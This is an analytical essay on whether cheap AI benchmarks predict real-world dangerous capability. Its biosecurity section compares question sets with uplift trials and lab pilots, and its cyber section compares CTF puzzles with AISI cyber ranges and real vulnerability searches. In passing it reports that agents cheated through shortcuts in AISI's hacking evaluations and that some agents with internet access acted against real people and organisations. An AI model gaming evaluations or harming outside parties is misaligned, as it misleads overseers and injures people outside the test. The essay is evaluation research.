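From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the virology score hardly changed and the protocols got worse, with one more critical failure on average. The Opus 4.6 group had one day less, which may explain the worse protocols. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the virology score rose by nine percentage points and the average number of critical failures fell by 2.3. This is the fairest comparison in the table because both groups had the same time limit. The two measures improved together here, but three models with ten or twelve users each are too few to establish a general relation between them.

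Time limits also complicate the earlier results. The average protocol score rose from 0.498 with Opus 4 to 0.668 with Opus 4.5, but the Opus 4.5 trial allowed four days and the Opus 4 trial only two. The control groups improved as well. Dividing each score by the uplift that Anthropic reports recovers the controls' averages:

- Opus 4 trial: 0.498 / 1.82 = 0.27
- Opus 4.5 trial: 0.668 / 1.97 = 0.34

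The score with AI rose by 34%, but uplift rose by only 8%. Comparing the two AI groups alone would overstate the newer model's contribution, because part of the improvement came from the longer deadline.

A second pair of tests is less encouraging. On automated questions about creative biology, the score rose from 0.524 for Opus 4.5 to 0.603 for Opus 4.6. In a related trial, 20 molecular biologists with PhDs spent up to 20 hours writing reports on new biological methods. Those with AI scored about twice as high as those without, but the two models' results did not differ significantly. The trial was small enough to miss a modest improvement, so it doesn't show that the higher automated score was meaningless.

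The newest models make the comparison even harder. Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the virology test, about the same as Mythos Preview, and did slightly worse on the design task. Yet Anthropic says experts called it the strongest model they had evaluated. Anthropic reports that its successor, Mythos 5.1, scored 0.58 on an updated version of the test, where Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Biologists who had tried both models rated Mythos 5.1's help as equal to or lower than Mythos 5's. All these test scores are far above the experts' average of 0.221, the level at which Anthropic considers a result notable, so that threshold no longer distinguishes between strong models.

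The two Mythos cards report no further round of the protocol trial, but they do report exercises that paired biologists with AI experts on a harmless topic, protecting a crop from disease. With Mythos 5, two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a plant disease specialist. With Mythos 5.1, the specialists' teams finished slightly ahead, but graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. Every team had AI, so these exercises test whether a model can make up for missing expertise, not how much it helps compared with the internet alone. With only five or six teams in each exercise, the change in which group did better could easily be due to chance.

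### A small laboratory pilot and a missing trial

Laboratory work can expose problems that someone reading a plan would miss. In the Los Alamos pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. The researchers confirmed success by testing the samples for the protein.

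On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had succeeded. If AI made no difference, a final gap at least this favourable to AI would occur by chance about half the time. An expert helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap.

The pilot's lessons about method are more useful than its results. In early practice sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could use video and audio kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. A grader reading those instructions away from the equipment might not have noticed the error. The researchers also concluded that their task was too easy to reveal much uplift, and recommended tasks that almost nobody in the control group can finish. The Active Site trial suggests a limit to this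 advice, since so few people in either group finished its core tasks that the comparison had little statistical power.

Both laboratory studies used novices. With AI, novices have improved on written tasks but shown no clear gain in the laboratory. Trained biologists have been tested only on written tasks, and as of early December 2026 there appeared to be no public trial that randomly assigned them to do laboratory work with or without AI. We therefore can't tell whether the gains on written tasks would carry over to laboratory work for people who already have the manual skills.

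The indirect evidence about experts is mixed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, says that uplift may depend on the user's expertise, and that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. In OpenAI's 2024 study, the experts gained more than the students. Among the chemists who tested Mythos 5, those with more expertise also got more from it. However, several specialists who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least. One warned that people may not notice a model's errors outside their own field.

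OpenAI has recently brought its testing closer to real laboratory work by using a simulated lab. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to design an experiment, operate simulated instruments and recover from mistakes over what would be several weeks of work. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying. The test also has no human user, so it can't measure how much the model would help one.

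### Is a graded plan a criterion?

Whether expert-graded plans are direct evidence depends on the developer's claim. If the claim is that a model helps people write better plans, a controlled trial with expert grading tests that claim directly, and a question set can be checked against its results. If the claim is that the model helps people make a virus, the graded plan is still a proxy, though a better one than an exam because it includes the user, takes many hours and requires the parts of the work to fit together. But Anthropic warns that written protocols "may correlate poorly to real-world execution", and says that a large gap would remain even after a perfect score.

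The recount of notebooks from the Active Site trial gives some idea of the size of that gap. A competent grader could have spotted the unworkable cloning plans from the text alone, but more than half of the people with workable plans also failed. On this evidence, a bad plan predicts failure better than a good plan predicts success. Even a bad plan doesn't prove that someone will fail if the grader sees only a first draft, because people can discover a mistake in the laboratory and try again.

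Grading can also introduce errors. Mythos 5 lost marks on the automated design task because its answers were shorter and often skipped small steps that earn marks under the rubric. Anthropic did not think the lower score reflected a real loss of ability. In a human trial, a similar rubric could give AI users higher marks simply for writing more. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people with AI wrote about 38 more words per answer, and their answers were slightly less clear.

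Researchers could check the grades by having trained technicians carry out plans for a harmless organism, without telling them the grades or which plans were written with AI. If the plans with higher grades worked more often, that would be evidence that the grades predict success in the laboratory. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the Active Site trial and Zhang and colleagues' study, calls for a similar experiment, in which a novice designs a protocol with AI and trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. That experiment would also test a realistic threat, since a novice who can pay someone else to do the laboratory work may not need to learn it.

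## Hacking puzzles compared with simulated corporate networks

Checking a cheap test against a more realistic one is easier in hacking than in biology, because researchers don't have to recruit volunteers and watch them for eight weeks. The same model can attempt a set of puzzles and then attack a simulated network within days. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has published both kinds of result for several models. The proxy is a model's score on hacking puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), and the criterion is how far the model gets in attacking a simulated network, called a cyber range.

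### Scoring a puzzle

Each attempt at a CTF puzzle either passes or fails. AISI usually gives a model five attempts at each puzzle and averages the results. A model that solved one puzzle in all five attempts and another in two of five would score (5/5 + 2/5) / 2 = 70% on the pair.

AISI sorts its roughly 95 puzzles by the experience a person would need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 of them. Of these, 18 need a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit people with one to three years in the field, 19 suit people with three to ten years, and 8 are for experts with more than ten. Because there are only eight expert puzzles, a model that reliably solves one more raises its expert score by 12.5 percentage points.

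Each puzzle is self-contained and tests a particular skill, such as cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), so evaluators can tell from a low score which skill the model lacks. But the model never has to choose among twenty machines, or use something it found on one to get into another.

A correct string does not always demonstrate the skill either, because an agent that reaches it by a shortcut may have skipped the steps that require that skill. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

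Hard puzzles may also be a poor test of whether a model could help with ordinary crime. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that real attacks are much simpler than most CTFs, because criminals want easy money and aren't interested in testing their skills. If so, a model could fail every expert puzzle and still be useful to a criminal, which would weaken any inability argument based on those puzzles.

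### Attacking a simulated network

AISI's first two ranges are "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower". The Last Ones simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no login details, and must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system and has seven steps. It has proved the harder of the two, so the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty.

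AISI reports the *completion rate* (the share of attempts that reach the end) and the average number of steps completed. Each attempt has a *token budget*, a limit on how many tokens (words or parts of words) the model can read and write.

Long chains can separate models that look alike on single tasks. Suppose that one model succeeds at 94% of individual steps and another at 99%. If an attack required 32 such steps in a row, with no second chances, their completion rates would be:

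- 0.94³² = 14%
- 0.99³² = 72%

Real steps vary in difficulty and an agent can usually try again, so these figures only illustrate how small differences add up.

The average number of steps can also mislead, because it combines complete and failed attempts. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32 steps over ten attempts and completed all 32 in three of them. Those three attempts account for 96 of the 220 steps, which leaves 124 for the other seven, or about 18 each. On average, the failed attempts therefore ended a little past halfway.

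Success on early steps is also weak evidence of success on later ones. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes the same problem on a larger scale. In its 1,148 automatically built test networks, agents were substantially better at getting into a first machine than at keeping an attack going across several.

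### Do the rankings agree?

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the clearest case of models that scored alike on easier puzzles but differed on a range. Mythos Preview solved more than 85% of the apprentice-level puzzles, but GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had similar scores, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?*. On the range, called The Last Ones, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. No earlier model had finished the range.

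CTFs could distinguish a stronger model from a weaker one if they were hard enough. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert puzzles in April. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports a later comparison in which Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 52.4%.

The table lists models with results on both kinds of test. The percentages are for expert puzzles only, but the written comparisons cover all four levels.

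| Model | CTFs | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | About 22 steps; finished 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview (April) | 73%, later 68.6% | 22 steps; finished 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | No more than 16 steps; finished none |
| Opus 4.6 | Similar to GLM-5.2 | 16 steps; finished none |
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Opus 4.6 | Similar to Opus 4.5, below Opus 4.6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Opus 4.5 | Below Sonnet 4.5 |

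The two tests produce roughly the same ranking, with GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in the lead and GPT-5.4 well behind. The order of the top two on expert puzzles depends on whether one uses the earlier or the later score for Mythos Preview, and the difference is within the margin of error. Their results on the simulated networks are just as hard to tell apart, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true completion rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

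The two open-weight models fit the pattern less well, doing worse on the simulated network, The Last Ones, than their puzzle results suggested. On puzzles, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, but on The Last Ones it matched one released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro equalled Opus 4.5 on puzzles but did worse on The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the strongest models even when it was released.

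The token budget was 2.5 million per puzzle and 100 million per range attempt, but this doesn't seem to explain the different results. When AISI raised the puzzle budget to 50 million tokens and used its full set of puzzles, the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones. AISI can't tell whether the open-weight models stalled on the ranges because they couldn't do a particular step or because they lost track of a long plan. It considers the range comparison weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges but many puzzles, though its other ranges gave broadly consistent results.

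Ranges are harder than puzzles, and not only because they take longer. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest puzzles on every attempt. Each would take a human expert 8 to 12 hours. On the 20-hour range, its best published result is 6 completions in 10 attempts, even with forty times as many tokens. Working across many machines probably adds difficulty, though AISI's estimates of human time are rough.

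The 6 in 10 result came from a later checkpoint (a newer version of the same model). This checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The improvement on The Last Ones could be luck, since two equally good versions would show a gap at least this large in the newer one's favour about 18% of the time. Luck is less likely to explain the whole change, given the first completions of Cooling Tower. A developer who relied on the April result would have had outdated information about the model, even though its name had not changed.

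### How the budget changes the result

Models get further on a cyber range when evaluators let them use more tokens, so a score applies only to the token budget used in the test. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* describes an AISI chart that plots steps completed against tokens used. Older models such as GPT-4o level off early, while the curves for the newest models rise steeply after the first million tokens. A test that stopped at one million would have missed much of the difference between them. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens and expected it to get further with more.

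Token limits also lower scores on puzzles. Under the limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest puzzles every time. Without the limit, it solved all six every time, so its failures on the sixth came from running out of tokens rather than a lack of ability. AISI keeps the cap so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. The cap is sensible for tracking a trend, but a capped score is weak evidence that a model can't do something.

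Stopping attempts early has a similar effect. On a newer range called Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 attempts with a median time of 42.6 hours, so at least six of them took that long or longer. If evaluators had stopped every attempt after one day, they would have recorded those six as failures.

The same number of tokens can also cost very different amounts. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. The extra attempts would help if the model's failures were mostly bad luck, but not if it always got stuck in the same place. A comparison at a fixed number of tokens cannot show how much harm a criminal could do with a fixed sum, which is closer to what a government wants to know.

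### What the ranges leave out

The main objection to The Last Ones and Cooling Tower as evidence of danger is that they have no security staff, little of the defensive software that companies often use, and no penalty for setting off an alert. An agent can try every attack it can think of, however conspicuous, and still get full marks. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

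Even a small risk of detection at each step could make a long attack much less likely to succeed. If a defender had an independent 5% chance of noticing and ending the attack at each of the 32 steps, only about 19% (0.95³²) of otherwise successful attempts would survive. A completion rate of 60% would fall to about 12%. The 5% is invented, and no published measurement from these ranges could replace it.

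Some evidence suggests that agents are easy to notice. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested six AI systems on simulated networks and found that they set off decoys and left warning signs under defensive pressure. Their performance was also unstable between runs. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, which reports a hacking trial with human participants, calls for tests with active defenders.

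The objection matters more for some targets than others, because real defenders vary widely. In 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA had a team of human experts run the same attack plan against two critical infrastructure organisations at the same time. According to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), staff at one organisation took affected machines off the network within 20 minutes, while nobody at the other responded. The experts gained control of the main Windows network at both. An undefended range may be a fair stand-in for the organisation that never responded, and even a quick response does not guarantee that an attack will fail.

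Some other differences from real attacks raise the score, and others lower it. As with the puzzles, the builders planted weaknesses for the agent to find. They also gave it access to the network at the start, so part of the attacker's work was already done. The lack of human help holds an agent back more in a chain than in a single puzzle, because an agent that gets stuck on one step can't attempt the rest. For example, Mythos Preview's first attempts at Cooling Tower ended in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so they provided almost no evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

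A range is therefore still a proxy for the threat task, though a more demanding one than a puzzle. Evaluators can check CTF scores against range results, but they also need to check predictions based on those results against something harder.

### A hardened range

Zero Energy, which AISI spent five months building, provides part of that check. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route in. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), AISI reported that the two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, had solved it in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

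The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Mythos 5, and came close to completing the whole range on average. The model still failed on a hardened range, so its near-perfect performance on an undefended one did not predict success against defenses.

Scores on single tasks would have been an even worse guide. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on short tasks and on long scenarios that require a whole attack. The first four rows below come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, and the last comes from AISI.

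| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy | None solved | 11 of 11 |

On the short network tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol was already so close to the maximum score that its successor could gain only six points, but the success rate on long scenarios more than doubled. An evaluator who ran only the short network tasks would have seen a minor update, even though the newer model could do something that the older one could not do at all.

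Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces the long scenarios, notes that models often perform well on individual tasks but fail to put them in sequence. It concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk. For a model that can't yet combine its skills, these tests seem more likely to overestimate the risk, because they don't measure that failure. But they do underestimate how much the risk grows over time, because a model that learns to combine skills it already had will become much more dangerous while its single-task scores hardly change.

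Zero Energy is harder than AISI's earlier ranges, but it only partly addresses the objection that such ranges lack defenders. It had automated protection on individual machines, but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that AISI had turned off some Windows security features for technical reasons, and that the network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services most organisations rely on. Zorz also reports that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Given these limits, it is unsafe to assume that the success rate would be near 100% in a well-run company.

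The evasion scores add to this doubt because avoiding detection was the only short-task skill in which GPT-6 Astra was no better than its predecessor. Active defenders would presumably test that skill most, so a range with people responding to alerts might show a smaller gap between the two models than Zero Energy did.

AISI has also tried several models on a test copy of its own research platform, with detection systems identical to the live version's. Every model found weaknesses worth fixing, but the exercise does not provide the missing completion rate because the models could find weaknesses without completing an attack.

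Making these tests more realistic also makes them more dangerous to run. AISI used to give agents internet access during some hacking evaluations, because a real attacker would have it. In August 2026 it disclosed that agents in a few runs had used that access to act against real people and organisations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest evaluations and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of each run.

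## Hacking benchmarks compared with attacks on real software

Puzzles and most ranges test models on planted flaws, and other hacking benchmarks use published ones. High scores on either are evidence of danger only if high-scoring models also do well against current software, whose flaws nobody has marked.

### Finding a flaw, using it and reaching a goal

Doing well against real software can mean at least three things, and each gives a different criterion:

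- *Discovery* is finding a security flaw that nobody has reported.
- *Exploitation* is turning a flaw into a working attack (an exploit), such as one that runs the attacker's own code on the machine.
- *Reaching a goal* is getting something an attacker would want, such as private files, from a system that its owner has configured and defended.

A model can find flaws in software and still fail to turn them into working exploits. Mozilla used Claude Opus 4.6 to find flaws in its Firefox browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). But *Claude Mythos Preview Autonomously Finds and Exploits Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 turned Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. An exploit that works in a test can still fail on a deployed system, either because a defence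 stops it or because the system never runs the faulty code.

In *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, Yan arranges similar outcomes as a pyramid, with the attacker's goal at the top. Real attackers don't always start at the bottom. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* that most breaches involve methods such as stolen passwords, badly configured systems, phishing and unpatched flaws. A model that is poor at finding vulnerabilities could therefore still reach an attacker's goal.

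### Tests built from published flaws

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of this kind, uses 1,507 flaws that Google's automated testing service had found in 188 open-source projects and that developers had since fixed. In the standard version, the agent gets the old code and a short description of the flaw, and must write an input that triggers it. The input passes if it crashes the old program but not the repaired one. The task falls somewhere between discovery and exploitation, because the agent doesn't have to find the flaw itself and a crash is not yet an attack.

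GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.4% of the flaws with the description and 3.5% without it. The 3.5% somewhat understates how often it found flaws, because an agent that finds a different flaw in the old code gets no credit.

Wang and colleagues also compared their score with how well models find bugs in real software. They ran two models on the latest versions of 431 projects without giving them any bug descriptions, then examined the resulting crashes by hand.

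| Model | CyberGym score | New flaws in 431 projects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9.4% | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 22 |

They conclude that CyberGym is "a reliable proxy for agents' real-world cybersecurity capabilities". Two models are weak evidence for that, because even if the score had nothing to do with discovery, the higher-scoring model would still have done better at discovery about half the time. The discovery test was also very similar to the benchmark, since both involved memory errors in similar programs and used crashes as the sign of a flaw. The check is still more useful than most because it includes the number of projects searched.

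The models in that check now look weak. The security company depthfirst reports in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that the best scores were about 20% in mid-2025, that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in April 2026, and that several companies have since claimed more than 90%. An audit in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) found inconsistent materials in 338 of the 1,507 tasks (22.4%), so any score above 90% must include passes on some of those tasks. A gap between 91% and 95% may therefore mean very little.

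Withholding the description of the flaw would make the test harder. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) has 920 tasks in which agents must find a flaw, prove that it exists and repair it. Agents were good at the repairs but had much more trouble finding flaws and proving that they existed. These flaws had also been published, so information about them may have been in a model's training data. In the original CyberGym, four models did about as well on flaws published after their training data ended as on older ones, which suggests that memorization was not the main reason for their success. However, there were few newer flaws, and those four models are old.

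### From a crash to an attack

In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested exploitation by giving models 898 published flaws, each with an input that triggers it, and two hours per flaw to build an attack that runs unauthorised code. They first ran the test with standard defences off, then turned the defences on and had the models retry the tasks they had solved. The table compares the results with the models' scores on AISI's expert puzzles.

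| Model | AISI's expert puzzles | ExploitGym, defences off | ExploitGym, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 54 | 3 |

GPT-5.4 came last on both the puzzles and the defended tasks, but its puzzle score was a poor guide to how far behind it was. It solved about three quarters as many puzzles as GPT-5.5 but one seventh as many defended tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were level on puzzles, yet Mythos Preview solved twice as many defended tasks. Some of that lead may come from Mythos Preview's slightly different instructions.

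CyberGym separates the strongest models no better. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists a score of 83.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, almost the same as Mythos Preview's 83.1. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 25% with two hours per task and 35% with six. Mythos Preview's figures work out as:

- two hours: 157 / 898 = 17%
- six hours: 204 / 898 = 23%

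The two sets of runs may have used different settings, but half a point on CyberGym gave no hint of a gap this large.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, published by Anthropic. Strong models still differ in their ability to exploit a known flaw, but triggering one has become too easy to distinguish between them. All the models could reach or trigger a set of 41 flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. With the same software, only Mythos Preview went on to run its own code, which it did in 21 cases.

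### When the agent has to choose where to look

Even ExploitGym gives the agent a flaw to start with. *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by Wiz Research and Irregular, gives some idea of how agents perform with less information. The two companies built ten websites, each with a flaw modelled on a real case and a hidden string to recover. In the second half of 2025, they tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on one website at a time, in the usual CTF format. All three models solved the same nine websites.

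On three of the nine, the models succeeded in only 30% to 60% of runs. Wiz and Irregular count these as solved because a run costs about $2 and an attacker can try again. At a 30% success rate, five runs would give an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵).

The companies then gave the agents the whole domain that hosted the websites and asked them to find what they could. The flaws were the same, but the agents no longer found all nine, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped from site to site and often failed to follow up promising leads. The CTF format therefore overstated what the models could do with a vaguer target. This should not reassure defenders much, since a success still cost less than about $10.

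Wiz also had an agent investigate a real break-in at one of its customers to find out how the attacker had got in. The agent took about 500 actions over an hour and found nothing. A human investigator then found the way in within about five minutes. The comparison was uneven because the investigator had watched the agent fail, and the agent had started with three misleading leads. But misleading leads are normal in real attacks, and a puzzle with one website and one flaw can include very few of them.

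### A live university network

Lin and colleagues, a team led from Stanford, ran the closest comparison of puzzle scores with results on a deployed system. They paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to look for flaws in a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines, and gave AI agents the same job. One agent was their own system, ARTEMIS, which divides the work among many sub-agents and checks findings before submitting them. Each finding earned points for its severity, from 1 to 8, plus points for technical difficulty.

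The better version of ARTEMIS, which combined several models, submitted 11 findings, nine of them valid. It scored 95.2, higher than nine of the ten professionals. It has no published puzzle score, but three other agents do. Cybench, in the table below, is a set of 40 CTF challenges.

| Agent software | Model | Cybench | Live network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 |
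| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 |

With GPT-5 as the model, ARTEMIS and the simpler CyAgent scored almost the same on puzzles, but ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as high on the network, where it beat half the professionals and CyAgent beat none. In CyAgent, GPT-5 did better than Claude Sonnet 4 on puzzles and slightly worse on the network. I wouldn't read much into that reversal, since each network score comes from a single run, but the gap between ARTEMIS and CyAgent is harder to dismiss.

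Persistence probably explains part of the difference. CyAgent marked its work complete in under two hours, while ARTEMIS worked for the full ten hours that counted. A short puzzle doesn't measure that kind of persistence. Two other agent systems scored zero because they refused the task, although ARTEMIS got the same models to do it. An evaluator who tested only those two systems could easily have mistaken their refusals for inability.

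ARTEMIS also missed flaws that people had found. Lin and colleagues picked four of them and gave it hints, ranging from a detailed description to just the name of the machine. ARTEMIS found all four at least once, though not at every level of hint. They conclude that it had more trouble recognising where a flaw might be than doing the technical work that followed. If so, a test like CyberGym, which starts with a description of the flaw, leaves out the part that agents have the most trouble with. Such a test might still be a fair guide to what an agent could do for a skilled attacker who supplies the hints.

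The exercise used a real university network, but the IT staff knew about it and let through actions that they would normally have blocked. The professionals had ten hours, while a commercial test usually takes one or two weeks. The models tested are now more than a year old. Rathod (2026), summarising Anthropic's system card, reports that Mythos Preview solved every Cybench challenge, so Cybench scores can no longer predict anything about the strongest models.

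### Mythos Preview and the maintainers

Much larger numbers come from Anthropic, which announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and initially limited access to selected organisations. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, called the model "strikingly capable" at computer security. The company then used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By late May, the findings that the model itself rated as high or critical in severity stood as follows:

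- 6,202 findings in total
- 1,752 that reviewers, mostly at independent security firms, had checked
- 1,587 of those that were real (90.6%)
- 1,094 of those that were real and also high or critical (62.4%)

Anthropic multiplies 6,202 findings by 62.4% and expects nearly 3,900 serious flaws. This assumes that the unchecked findings are as likely to be serious flaws as the checked ones, which would be wrong if reviewers checked the most convincing findings first.

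A 90.6% confirmation rate is impressive for an automated search, but software maintainers have sometimes disagreed about which findings are real vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview's first scan of curl, a data-transfer tool used in phones, cars and servers around the world, listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team judged three to be false alarms and one to be an ordinary bug. That left one low-severity vulnerability, according to *curl up 2026 summary* by curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026).

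The same thing happened on a larger scale in November, when Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

- 5 were vulnerabilities
- 36 were ordinary bugs
- 3 were not bugs
- 1 was completely wrong

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real defect but only 5 (11%) identified a vulnerability, so the confirmation rate depends heavily on which counts as success. curl is a hard test because its developers have tested it heavily for decades and have recently become stricter about what they call a vulnerability. Stenberg also isn't sure which model the service uses.

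Other maintainers also seem to think the model exaggerates severity. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), of the security company VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public ledger. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

Garrity also doubts Anthropic's confirmation rate, because the ledger listed 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because another 2,096 findings had gone to maintainers and had no confirmed fix, and withdrawing a bad report is presumably quicker than repairing a real flaw. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not explain the discrepancy.

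The small number of fixes is a poor measure of the model's ability. The dashboard, as quoted by Openwall (2026), showed 1,596 disclosed flaws and 97 patched ones on 22 May. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they had no time to write patches. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, finds the low patch rate strange and objects that Anthropic asks outsiders to trust figures they can't examine. Anthropic says it withholds details because attackers could use them before users have updated their software. That is a good reason, but it means outsiders must largely take the company's word for the total.

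### What the searches missed

Confirmation rates measure *precision*, the share of reported flaws that are real, but not *recall*, the share of real flaws that the model reports. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) argues that tests of hacking agents should measure both, along with duplicate reports, because a test with a single goal captures none of them. Nobody can calculate recall directly for real software, because nobody knows how many flaws it contains.

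Testers can measure what share of the flaws a system finds if they plant the flaws themselves. The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, scored automated systems on flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source programs. The systems also found 18 real flaws, which shows that systems built to find planted flaws can find real ones too. But the total number of real flaws is unknown, so the share found can't be calculated. And because the 18 is a combined count for all the systems, it doesn't show whether those that scored best on planted flaws also found more of the real ones.

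curl gives a rough idea of how much a single search can miss. In late May Stenberg expected the total of published vulnerabilities for 2026 to reach 30 by the end of June. By November the team had confirmed 81. Some of the later ones may have entered the code after Mythos Preview's scan, and the team has become stricter about what it counts. But many were probably there in May, when the scan found one. Stenberg's verdict at the time was that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing. The later reports suggest something less reassuring, which is that plenty of flaws remained for others to find, often with AI tools of their own.

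### Trials on the UK government's own systems

*When AI Leaves the Lab*, from Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes a month of weekly sessions in which teams from nine public organisations used AI models to scan code they had already published. They made 407 findings for £13,000 in model costs, or about £32 each. The teams fixed all the critical ones. Other findings were problems that staff already knew about and had guarded against in other ways.

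The Centre warns that a high benchmark score "does not necessarily translate into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities". It thinks the choice of model mattered less than how teams used it, and that the best results came from giving models narrow jobs within a larger process. This fits the ARTEMIS results. But the Centre doesn't break the findings down by model, so the trial supports this view but doesn't test it. The £32 also excludes the time staff spent checking each finding, which may well have cost more than the models.

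In AISI's exercise on its own research platform, asking a model to review the source code took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws, according to *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. But it used the most human time, because experienced engineers had to sort through the reports, many of which described problems that were minor or impossible to exploit. Letting an agent attack the running system gave clearer results, because the agent had to prove a flaw by exploiting it rather than just report it. One model combined five separate steps to reach other users' data, for under £150.

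### Unpublished failures and underrated models

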